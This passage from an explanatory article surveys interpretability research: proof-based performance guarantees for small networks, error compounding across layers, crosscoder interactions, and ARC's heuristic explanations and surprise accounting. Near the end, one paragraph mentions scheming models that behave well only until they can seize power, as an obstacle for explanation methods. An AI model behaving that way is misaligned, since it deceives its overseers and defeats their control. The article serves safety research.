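Knowing how the parts depend on each other can greatly improve such a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same quantity y. When y is 0, the first part is 0 and the second is 10, give or take 0.1. When y is 1, the first part is 10 and the second is 0, give or take 0.1. The sum is never below 9.9. But taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of −0.1, because it combines values that cannot occur together. Adding the second part's average for each y to the first part, and taking the worst case only of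 the remaining 0.1, gives exactly 9.9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof's guarantee dropped from 0.702 to 0.349.

### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues measured how much of a network a proof leaves unexplained by counting unexplained dimensions, the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure used in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into three 64-by-64 tables, for what the head attends to, what it copies, and the direct effect of the last number. Together they contain 12,288 numbers, which rounds to 2¹⁴.

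Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter, but the number of unexplained dimensions alone does not show whether an explanation is accurate. Some of the proofs simplified the attention table to a single pattern, in which attention depends only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better for networks whose attention table fitted this pattern more closely. This is evidence that the guarantee also reflects how faithful the explanation is.

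### Why small errors compound

The single pattern fits the attention table very well, but the table is the product of four matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Most of these errors are unrelated and do not build up, but the researchers had no short proof of that.

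The problem grows with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. At each layer, the limit on the error is

limit after the layer = K × limit before the layer + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total error after ten layers is about 295, even if the errors in practice stay close to 0.01.

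Some of the new error comes from features that contribute to the same neuron. If one feature contributes 1 to a neuron's total and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs ReLU(0), which is 0. Treating the features separately and adding the results gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1), which is 1. The method takes the largest feature at each neuron as the explanation and counts the effects of the others as error.

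In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. When they kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the second layer, the penalized crosscoder retained 63 percent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction considerably worse.

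Researchers have had more success with small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. It compared earlier, competing explanations of these networks by turning each into a proof, and its own new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a network with an MLP, which the networks of Gross and colleagues lacked. It aimed for explanations that bound the MLP's outputs without running it on every input, using computation proportional to the number of weights.

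### What each test accepts and rejects

Many small unexplained effects usually come close to cancelling out, as in the earlier example of 1,000 unneeded subcomponents. An explanation that omits them will therefore pass causal scrubbing. A proof has to cover the case where all the effects point the same way, so the explanation will fail that test unless someone can prove that this case never happens.

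If the effects are unrelated, the proof has rejected a good explanation. But if they line up on one input in 100,000, a causal scrubbing test with 10,000 inputs would probably miss those inputs. The explanation would then pass even though the network fails on exactly the inputs that the explanation does not cover.

Random swaps can also make a good explanation look bad. Combining pieces of 51 inputs may give the later layers a set of activations that no real input would produce, and this alone may make those layers fail. A proof avoids this problem. Its guarantee is valid even if the explanation behind it is poor, but the guarantee will then be weak or the proof long.

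A guarantee about accuracy covers only average performance. An accuracy of at least 95.3 percent on the task of finding the largest number still allows almost 790,000 wrong answers. The proof assumes the worst case for the unexplained parts of the network, but it treats all inputs as equally likely. Ruling out a rare but dangerous behaviour would require proving a different theorem about that behaviour.

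### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a compromise called a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate of a network's behaviour by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection.

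People already reason like this about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the natural estimate because no known pattern favours a particular digit. If someone found one, the estimate would change. Researchers who trace a circuit between two neurons similarly assume that no other neuron cancels its effect, whereas a proof would have to rule this out.

ARC tried the approach on the networks that find the largest of several numbers. It used an analysis similar to the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. However, an estimate can be wrong if the network has structure that nobody noticed.

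### Surprise accounting

To judge a heuristic explanation, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of learning how a fair coin landed. An explanation gains bits whenever it relies on something that could easily have been otherwise, so added details count against it. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the network's behaviour would still be to someone who knew only the explanation.

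ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, each true or false, so there are 256 combinations. Two halves of the circuit take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet its output is always true. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| What one has noticed | Surprise in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
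|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

It takes 1 bit to specify that the final gate is an OR. This reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, because an OR gate is true for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. The pattern of NOT gates alone saves barely more bits than it takes to describe. But together with the matching AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One half is therefore always true, so the final OR is always true.

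This method also deals with the problem of lookup tables in a principled way. A table that lists every output leaves no surprise in the outputs, but the table itself contains a lot of surprise. It is a good explanation only if nobody can find a shorter one, which might be the case for a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

### How far heuristic explanations have got

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks for testing such explanations. Some are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

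The smallest of these has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes about one mistake in 13,000 inputs. ARC's explanation predicts this error rate almost exactly and contains about 40 bits of surprise. Twenty-two of those bits come from two pairs of numbers inside the network that agree to about one part in 2,000. Training probably had to make them agree so closely, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. ARC also believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

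The researchers have not yet fully explained a network with 432 parameters that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They worked out what several of its neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, and used that idea to build a better network by hand. But most of the other neurons have too many connections to follow, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the accuracy well. Clear descriptions of several neurons would count as progress in most interpretability work, but here they leave the network's performance largely unexplained.

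ARC also uses a more practical test. An explanation passes if it estimates a network's behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. For the network with 432 parameters, 1,000 random inputs would usually estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

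Explanations could be most useful for events too rare to find by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Estimating the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about 3 million runs.

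In 2026, ARC reported that it could beat sampling at estimating the average output of wide MLPs with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the method, which doesn't run the networks at all. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

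These networks are untrained, so they have not learned anything that needs explaining. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. ARC still needs ways to identify the structure that training adds to the weights and to handle realistic data, which nobody can describe with a simple formula.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises a further difficulty with models that might be scheming, meaning that they behave well only until they have a chance to seize power. An explanation of such a model would have to include this plan, which contributes nothing to performance in training, while leaving out the many other details that also contribute nothing. Someone from ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier.

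In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, the organisation's executive director estimates that it has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The approach assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director thinks the first assumption is very likely to be true but the second is less likely than not.

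ARC does not expect people to be able to read the explanations. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would use it to predict what the network will do. If ARC succeeds, its explanations would therefore account for a network's performance without dividing that performance into parts that a person can understand.
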